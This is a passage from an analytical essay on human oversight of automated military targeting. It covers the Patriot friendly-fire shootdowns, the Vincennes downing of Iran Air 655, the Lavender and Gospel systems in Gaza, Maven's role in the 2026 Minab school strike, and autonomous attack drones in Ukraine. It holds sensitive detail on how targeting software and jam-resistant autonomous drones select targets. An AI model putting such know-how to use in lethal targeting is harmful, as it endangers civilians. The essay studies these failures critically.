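The Defense Science Board says the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley, in a more detailed account, says that the false track was a separate error and that the crew probably didn't know they had fired at an aircraft. If he is right, a working IFF system might not have saved White, because nobody had a reason to query his plane. An Army board later concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, but Hawley considers that hindsight.

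The F/A-18 shootdown is a poor example of automation bias. The people involved were trying to be more careful than before, but their precaution depended on everyone remembering that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

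Patriot therefore shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. The error rate per engagement was so much higher because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so the base rate of enemy targets was low, as in the farmland example.

Because of the low base rate, a missing IFF reply could also be weak evidence of an enemy on its own. The board said Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. If one flight in 200 failed to answer, there would have been about 205 silent friendly flights and only nine missiles. Speed and flight path would rule out most of the 205 as missiles.

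A false track can also provoke an attack by someone else. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board says the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. One of the ship's two guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books fell off desks in the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

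Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship's radar first detected the airliner. He had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

Aegis had recorded the radar tracks and every button the operators pressed. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared these recordings with what the crew remembered.

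| | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| IFF code | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving into position to attack |
| Type | No automatic identification | F-14 fighter |

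The wrong IFF code was probably a real signal from another aircraft. An operator had aimed the IFF equipment at the area around the airport, and it didn't follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code appeared only once, but the identification supervisor had already announced an F-14. Only one officer questioned the label, suggesting that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

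The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor who reported the descent had a console that would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. The officer who passed the reports to Rogers could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he trusted the people reporting it. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that couldn't show altitude in real time.

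The Pentagon's first public account contained similar errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. Without the recordings, that account might not have been corrected.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner as civilian?

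Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Aegis had identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft but that the crew hadn't recognised this. They repeated the claim in their 2026 comparison of West Point cadets and civilians, as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

The Navy's investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote in his review of it that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Standing orders required ships in the region to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 had such a label until the crew changed it to F-14.

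The recorded data fit an airliner but didn't prove that the aircraft was one. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. Crowe wrote that the sensors provided no clear evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14. An early press report, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, was closer to the truth when it said that sailors had misread the radar data.

The Aegis crew relied too much on one output, the stray IFF code, and misread another, the altitude. Aegis had not told them that the plane was civilian, so they had no correct identification to reject. The shootdown was therefore not a case of algorithm aversion, and the lesson is not simply to trust the machine more.

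The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because even without the F-14 label the aircraft was an assumed enemy that had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and didn't answer warnings. Crowe says in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that Rogers never received clear evidence that the plane had not come to join the fight. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

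Rogers's behaviour gives Crist's view some support. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held back because the ship detected no radar signals from it. This suggests he was still weighing evidence. An accurate report that the plane was climbing might have persuaded him to wait a little longer, although he had very little time left.

### Why the crews erred differently

The Patriot system gave the crew that shot down the Tornado a finished classification. The crew needed outside information to reject it, but their communications were too poor to provide it. The Vincennes crew had to identify the aircraft themselves from a code, a course and a changing altitude while fighting a battle. Laboratory research has found that people cope better with a machine's errors when it displays information than when it recommends a decision, but displaying information helps only if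 someone has time to read it correctly.

Both crews also treated silence as a sign of hostility, but silence is strong evidence of an enemy only if a harmless aircraft would almost certainly have answered. The Tornado didn't answer because its equipment had failed. The airliner didn't respond to nine radio warnings, but five were on a military emergency channel that commercial pilots wouldn't answer, according to the Navy's briefing. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

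### Authority and training

Patriot and Aegis have very similar settings, which range from manual identification to firing unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy used them differently.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Automatic mode by default | People identify tracks even when the system can do it |
| Authority to fire | Battery crews, in self-defence against anti-radiation missiles | On the Vincennes, only the captain or the tactical action officer |
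| Attitude in training | Trust the system and act quickly | The equipment can fail, so seek more information |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army was biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human, and that either approach can fail. Their evidence about the Army is strong because it matches the British board's findings, but their evidence about the Navy is weaker. The training manual they quote dates from 1991, so it can't show how the Vincennes crew trained before 1988. Its guidance is also for sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the right IFF response, so a crew could follow the manual's advice to distrust its equipment and still shoot down an airliner.

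The Navy rated the Vincennes at the highest level of readiness, but the ship left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises that crews normally completed first. In a later exercise against 17 attacking aircraft, the crew told friend from foe mainly by encrypted military IFF, which would not help them tell an airliner from an enemy fighter. Like the Patriot crews, they had too little practice in training at recognising harmless aircraft that looked like threats.

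Rogers also moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him in the control room and gave that officer's usual post to someone less qualified. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on incoming reports. Rogers had gained a more experienced adviser, but that adviser passed on the false report of a descent without checking it.

Patriot crews also had to stay alert while almost nothing happened. Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for Army air defence, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* says Vane worried about the crews' lack of vigilance and their "unwarranted trust in automation". His concern fits the experiments in which volunteers stopped noticing a steady machine's failures.

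Hawley found that after the 1991 war the Army had cut training, put less experienced people in Patriot crews, and assessed them on routine drills. He thinks more automation usually calls for more expertise, since operators have to understand the system well enough to know when it is wrong. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. But he doubts that any amount of training would make people reliable at supervising such systems.

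### What changed, and whether it worked

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign and so shot down no more friendly aircraft. But Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so the campaign didn't show whether they could get permission in time to intercept one. Hawley says there is often too little time to ask. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

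The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing Mode 4 and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. But training did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of later software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. The changes didn't eliminate these mistakes, though they may have become rarer, since Hawley gives no error rates.

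The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended that a controller check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. Both changes are promising because they detect the fault before a missile crew has to decide whether to fire.

After Flight 655, Crowe recommended that Aegis's large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that vital information be separated from the rest. Crist ordered a correction to the rule that labelled everything from Iran an assumed enemy, and suggested adding stress to battle simulations. Correcting that rule may matter most if Crowe was right that Rogers would have fired even without the crew's errors. The investigation ended within weeks of the shootdown, too early to show whether any of these changes worked.

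Some of the Navy's design problems persisted. *Machine Failing (2024)* describes the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

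*Machine Failing* also traces the Patriot and Vincennes accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls such risks design problems rather than operator problems, and wants systems certified before the military awards a contract. Patriot's automatic mode, borrowed from Safeguard, and the Vincennes display, which did not show altitude, both support this view. Hawley adds that the Pentagon usually waits until a system is almost finished to test how people use it, by which time it is too late to redesign it. But better software would not necessarily have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, because a hasty change in procedure after the Tornado shootdown also contributed to it.

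### What accident inquiries leave out

Investigators start with cases where the checks failed. The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units in 2003, and most never shot at a friendly aircraft. Many of these probably had the same broad criteria and training as the units that did. To establish which factors made the difference, an inquiry would have to compare the two groups, and the British board's list of eight factors does not include such a comparison.

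Successful checks leave less evidence than failed ones. The Register quotes an account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting through a door and shouting "Don't shoot!" If he prevented a launch, he may have saved an aircrew without prompting an inquiry. When people wrongly reject a correct warning, that mistake also goes uncounted if the missile misses.

According to the Vincennes investigation, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio in the month before the shootdown. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. None of these challenges led to a shootdown, but even a challenge could be dangerous. On 8 June the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways pilot answered, turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another civilian plane.

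## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot and Vincennes crews thought something was about to hit them and had minutes at most to decide. Officers who approve air strikes on buildings or suspected fighters often face no such deadline, so they could spend hours on a doubtful target. But software can propose targets faster than a staff can study them. The two most prominent cases are Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the US and Israeli war with Iran, which began in February 2026. People formally approved the targets in both wars. Most public evidence of how they did so comes from anonymous officers and officials.

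### What Lavender and Gospel reportedly did

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two systems for different purposes. Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, searches surveillance data for buildings that militants may be using and recommends them to an analyst. According to The Conversation, a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" because it generated targets almost automatically.

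+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 with the Hebrew site Local Call, describes software called Lavender that gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The score estimates how likely the person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

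According to Progressive Hub, the investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had themselves used AI to generate targets. They said the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one officer described the human role as often only a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

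Abraham also reported that a tracking system called Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a marked man went home, often to his family. Nordot relays the sources' claim that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-level Hamas member, and as many as 100 in an attack on a commander.

The 2021 book *The Human–Machine Team* suggests that some in Israeli intelligence wanted faster approvals. Its pseudonymous author, who turned out to head an Israeli intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Anyone who sees approval as a bottleneck would consider a 20-second review an improvement over a longer one.

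### The reported error rate at the reported scale

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. If these reports are right and the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

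That number is uncertain even if the officers told the truth. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone could have moved the result by more than three percentage points either way, so the number of people wrongly marked could have been between about 2,400 and 5,000. The number also isn't a count of deaths, because the IDF didn't attack everyone Lavender marked.

Checking that a target was male would have caught very few of these errors. It could reveal that a marked phone now belonged to a woman, but a male teacher or policeman whom Lavender had mistaken for a fighter would pass. The officer who made this check resembled the rubber-stamping reviewer in the formal models, whose checks are usually worth less than the time they take.

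At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took an hour, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need 46 days. A large army could probably have done that over a long war, but it would have had to attack far fewer people in the first weeks.

### The IDF's denial and the later dispute

The IDF denied the central claims. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

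Having such a rule doesn't show how closely analysts followed it in October 2023. But six officers could describe only the work they had seen, so their accounts can't show how common 20-second reviews were across the army. Fortune (2024) and many other outlets repeated the claims within days but added little independent evidence.

Kahn and colleagues dispute the first accounts in a footnote to their comparison of West Point cadets and civilians. Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, they say the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The footnote gives reason to doubt the figure of 20 seconds but doesn't include another estimate of review times.

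The two accounts are also compatible, since commanders could have accepted a low confidence level while analysts hurried through the names that met it. One of Abraham's sources gave an explanation similar to that of Kahn and colleagues, saying that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the list included police and civil defence workers.

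### Software errors and the errors commanders accept

The error rate of a system that scores people depends on what score someone decides is high enough to make a person a target. Suppose each score is an accurate estimate of the chance that a person is a militant, and the software gives 10,000 people a score of 0.95, another 10,000 a score of 0.85 and another 10,000 a score of 0.70.

| Lowest score that counts as a target | People marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
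|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 17% |

The software is equally good in every row. A commander who lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 gets three times as many targets and ten times as many wrongly marked people. If, as the officers said, Lavender's error rate was 10 percent and commanders knew it, the commanders accepted those errors when they approved the lists.

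People also set the reported allowance for civilian deaths, and that decision could have led to more deaths than the software's mistakes. Suppose the IDF attacked 100 men whom Lavender had marked as low-level militants, and 10 of them were not militants. With an allowance of 15 civilian deaths per attack, the 10 mistaken attacks could kill up to 160 people, including the wrongly marked men. The other 90 attacks could kill up to 1,350 civilians, so the rule would have allowed most of the civilian deaths even if Lavender had made no mistakes. These figures are upper limits under the reported rule, not estimates of what happened.

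### A thousand targets in a day

US forces relied on the Maven Smart System when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system combined intelligence on one map, identified the best-placed unit for each strike and generated plans of attack.

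Maven also included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once a person nominates it.

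US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The military later said it had struck 6,000 in the first two weeks. Many of the strikes may have come from lists that officers had been compiling for years, so comparing the 1,000 suggestions with the 1,000 strikes does not show that staff approved nearly everything.

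A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that is a poor estimate of how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work in parallel and can start days before the first strike. For example, 50 reviewers working 12 hours each could have spent 36 minutes on every target.

There is better evidence that reviews were short. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a claim that AI can reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, says that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Each came with a large amount of intelligence, some several years old. Staff could have used the time saved to check this material, but Bloomberg reported that an order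 for an extensive assault in the last days of February left them much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same figures. Early reports put the death toll as high as 175.

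The UN mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building. Days after the attack, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) had already reported signs of a precision strike on a neighbouring military complex, possibly based on outdated information. The planners apparently thought the school was part of that complex.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that military personnel had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon put off a review of the intelligence behind the attack. By 23 October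 the Pentagon had not published the findings of its main inquiry. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold them back until after the November elections.

The fullest account of the cause comes from officials who described the unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. US databases had listed the site as a military facility for years. New walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, so the record was about nine years out of date. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

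One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The New York Times had reported in March that preliminary findings pointed to old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence organisation. The agency had given Iran's navy, which used the neighbouring base, a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. That may explain why nobody updated the record, but the 2019 note shows that at least one person had recognised what the site was.

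Nobody responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike. The Pentagon had cut its staff for this work by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. The evidence since then supports that view, because the precaution would have been easy, and anyone who looked at a recent commercial image would probably have seen a school.

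### Whether AI had a part

People began blaming AI for the Minab strike within days. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said this early speculation was wrong. At the time, investigators were still examining whether AI or other data-processing software had contributed, and Central Command would not comment.

Bloomberg's September report described AI's role as limited. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't in this case.

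Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a fair defence if Maven was not designed to check the age of records. But staff who skip a check because they believe the software is doing it will miss the error whether or not that belief is reasonable, and this looks like automation bias.

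A CNN report complicates this account. In *CNN*, a Greek summary of the network's July story, Σγούρδου (2026) says US personnel ignored warnings about old entries in the database. If so, at least one system did give a warning. The warnings may have appeared in an intelligence database but not in Maven, so that people working mainly from Maven's list never saw them. They may also have been so common that staff had learned to dismiss them. The unpublished inquiry might show which happened.

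People created the false record, failed to correct it, cut the staff who might have noticed it and approved the attack. The evidence does not support the claim that AI caused the strike. Nothing indicates that image-recognition software mistook the school for a base, so Maven's weak results in object-recognition tests have no known bearing on the Minab strike. Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, overstates the findings his article describes.

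AI still had some part, though Semafor's sources said before the September findings that it had none. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets and says that AI is not the main problem. These views are compatible, because old records have led to mistaken strikes before, and software that turns records into target lists in minutes lets a force act on many more of them before anyone rechecks them.

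It is harder to establish whether AI made such an error more likely. Staff working by hand might have attacked the same building, since it was in the same database. But they would probably have attacked fewer sites on the first day and had more time to look at each one.

### What approval consisted of

The retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on the Minab strike. He is probably right, and people probably also made the final decision on most strikes against those Lavender marked. How much their judgment contributed depends on how long they had to decide, what information they had that the software lacked, and whether they could say no.

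Review time is the easiest of these to measure, but it mainly helps identify reviews that were too short to have worked. Nobody can take 20 seconds to weigh the evidence that a man belongs to Hamas and do it properly. But a longer review isn't necessarily better. If everything in the Minab file came from the same old record, an officer could have spent an hour on it and become more certain of a mistake, while a minute may be enough to review a strike on a missile launcher that a drone has been watching all morning.

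The independent information available in the two wars was very different. According to the officers, the usual check in Gaza was of the target's sex, which is almost no help in judging whether a man is a fighter. Finding out more would have meant reading the raw intelligence or gathering new evidence, which takes skilled people a long time. In Minab, the commercial images were close to conclusive and needed little expertise to understand, but the reviewers apparently didn't look at them.

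If comparing a target's record with a recent image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. Central Command's former team of ten civilian-harm specialists could have done that in about two working days, while the one person who remained would have needed a month. Even under severe time pressure, the command could have checked every first-day target if it had kept the team and given it this job. Ten minutes would probably have been enough for a building with a football pitch and playground markings, though not for many other targets, such as an ordinary house.

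Officers in both wars seem to have had the formal authority to refuse a target, but refusing is harder when the organisation has already shown which answer it wants. The IDF had reportedly approved Lavender's lists in general, so an officer could accept a name without giving reasons but would presumably have had to explain rejecting one. In the American case, the president wanted an overwhelming assault within days. The civilian-harm specialists, whose job was to raise objections, never saw the site, so commanders had no objections from them to consider.

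One mistaken target also barely changes an error rate. If Minab had been the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the approval process would have been 99.9 percent accurate, even though that mistake killed 123 children. The real rate is unknown. The White House said all the targets were legitimate, while news organisations reported the destruction of other civilian buildings.

### Whether targeting now outruns verification

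At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned Congress that AI may move targeting faster than people can verify the results, Oliverio reported. The evidence from Minab only partly supports this warning. Time was short, but the record had been wrong for about nine years and the analyst's note had existed since 2019. A slower campaign would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to look for newer information.

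Six days after the hearing, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Pentagon says Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. The critics accept that people approve the strikes but doubt that approval gives those people enough control, and the Pentagon's position doesn't address that doubt.

The military's changes since the strike are a more substantial reply. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building has a civilian use. Analysts also use more public sources, and staff have stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

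These changes directly address the failure at Minab. Software can compare thousands of records with recent images without fatigue, and it should find inconsistencies such as a nine-year-old entry for a building that now has a playground. This may be the use of AI in targeting most likely to save civilians.

But it could also make people less likely to look for outdated records themselves. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated records and the software flags 16 of them. The other four are among the 984 targets that appear to have passed a check, so a reviewer would find, on average, only one for every 246 targets examined. Some Central Command staff relied on Maven to catch outdated records before it had these functions, and they will probably rely on it more now. Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and nobody changes the entry, the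 same building can appear again on a later list.

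## Drones that attack without a link to an operator

In Gaza and Iran, people formally approved the targets, even if they spent little time on them. Some drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have no radio link to an operator, so they select and attack targets without that approval. Nobody can correct or recall them after launch, so any human judgment has to come earlier.

### Why jamming leads to autonomy

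The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. The pilot's commands and the video both travel by radio, and a jammer near the target can drown out either. The ground can also block the signal when the drone flies low or far away. As a result, the pilot often loses the video in the last seconds of the attack, when steering matters most.

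According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said in 2024 that most FPV units were hitting only 30–50 percent of their targets, and new pilots as few as 10 percent, mainly because of jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so units could often send one or two drones at each target instead of eight or nine. Precision was modest, since Ukrainian forces expected only a hit within a "reasonable radius".

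These figures are a strong reason to automate the final approach but a much weaker reason to let drones choose their targets, because people still made the decisions to attack when CSIS did its research.

Flying without a link also makes a drone harder to detect. Russia's Molniya is a cheap plywood drone with a range of up to 40 km. Its AI version carries a camera and a computer but no control antenna, so Ukraine has no link to jam and no transmissions to detect (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected*, 2026). Ukrainian crews had to shoot it down with interceptor drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, told NV that Russia was using AI on ordinary Molniyas on all fronts (*Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026).

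### Homing on a target and choosing one

WhoWhatWhy describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes homing software. The operator locked a drone onto an old Lada, and the drone dived at the car by itself. Just before impact, the operator took back control to save the Lada for the next test.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a drone that kept its lock on a car and continued its attack after losing the signal. A person would still have chosen the target, but jamming would have removed the operator's chance to abort. Under the US directive, the drone would count as semi-autonomous, like a "fire and forget" missile.

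The operator has also seen the target very recently. According to CSIS, Ukrainian software can recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km an hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. In that time a soldier could surrender, or the drone could lock onto another vehicle by mistake, but much less can change than during a search of several minutes.

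A drone that chooses its own target works from a description of what to attack. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says that an operator can show the drone what a warehouse looks like, send it in a certain direction and tell it to attack the first one it sees. The operator may never have seen that warehouse and may not know whether it holds shells or flour. The drone also attacks the first object that fits the description, even if there is a much better match in the next street.

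### The test near Bakhmut

Nearly everything public about the first reported use of such drones to kill people comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. At a press event in June 2026, he told New Scientist that the drones had been used in a test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine.

Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. They had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and that the losses included "a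 couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test. A Ukrainian military unit ran it, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he has a reason to make them sound deadly. But his account is somewhat more credible because he described a modest result and said the unit never repeated the test on a larger scale.

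Even if he has every detail right, ten drones accounted for about three known targets, which falls well short of "everything will be dead". Several drones may have hit the same target, crashed or struck something that nobody counted. In a heavily contested sector, another weapon could have killed the soldiers before the piloted drones arrived. Without video, nobody can tell whether the men were fighting, already wounded or trying to surrender.

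The reason the project stopped is also unclear. Kokhanovskyy blames Ukrainian restrictions, which reportedly forbid using AI for the final stage of an attack on people. An academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test had shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. Kokhanovskyy is closer to the events, but the test's result, three targets for ten drones, would also have been a reason to stop.

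### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the attack with the help of Ukrainian officials and forensic experts, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the newspaper's evidence.

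The officials believe that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that its software was supposed to pick out propane tanks there. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching the tanks.

| What investigators reported | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No control antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering | Whether the software chose a target or flew to a fixed point |
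| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer in the wreckage | The drones could analyse images on board | What the software did with the images |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drones could find their way by camera | Whether they also searched for targets |
| Code listing kinds of object to recognise and attack | The software could choose a target | Whether it had chosen one before the fatal explosion |

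The code is the most important evidence, because a drone flying to a fixed point would not need an antenna either. Experts could read the code only because the Russians had not encrypted it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its models, but the public account of the code comes from the Ukrainian side.

Journalists saw two drones from the attack that had failed to explode, but The New York Times did not show wreckage of the one that killed the three people. It is reasonable to infer that drones of the same type in the same attack carried the same software. But the evidence that nobody was steering is much stronger than the evidence about what the fatal drone was aiming at when it exploded.

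Whether the drone was "fully autonomous", as many headlines called it, also depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software only decided which part to hit. That arguably makes the drone semi-autonomous under the US definition. If the target was a propane tank, the software chose it from a preset class of objects. The Bakhmut drones fit the definition of an autonomous weapon more clearly, because nobody had picked out the soldiers or the truck.

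The three people apparently died because of a navigation error, so even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. If the drone had worked as intended, it would have set off fuel at a city petrol station, which could have killed more people. The operators were responsible for choosing that target.

The drone-warfare researcher Kateryna Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. There may have been earlier cases that nobody could document. Beskrestnov says Russia used AI drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, and that the Molniya drone that Ukraine intercepted in July carried a circuit to blow it up if anyone opened its cover. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had unexploded drones and readable code to examine, but they may have neither after future attacks.

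In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing AI that selects its own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from attacks in these tests.

### What people can still decide before launch

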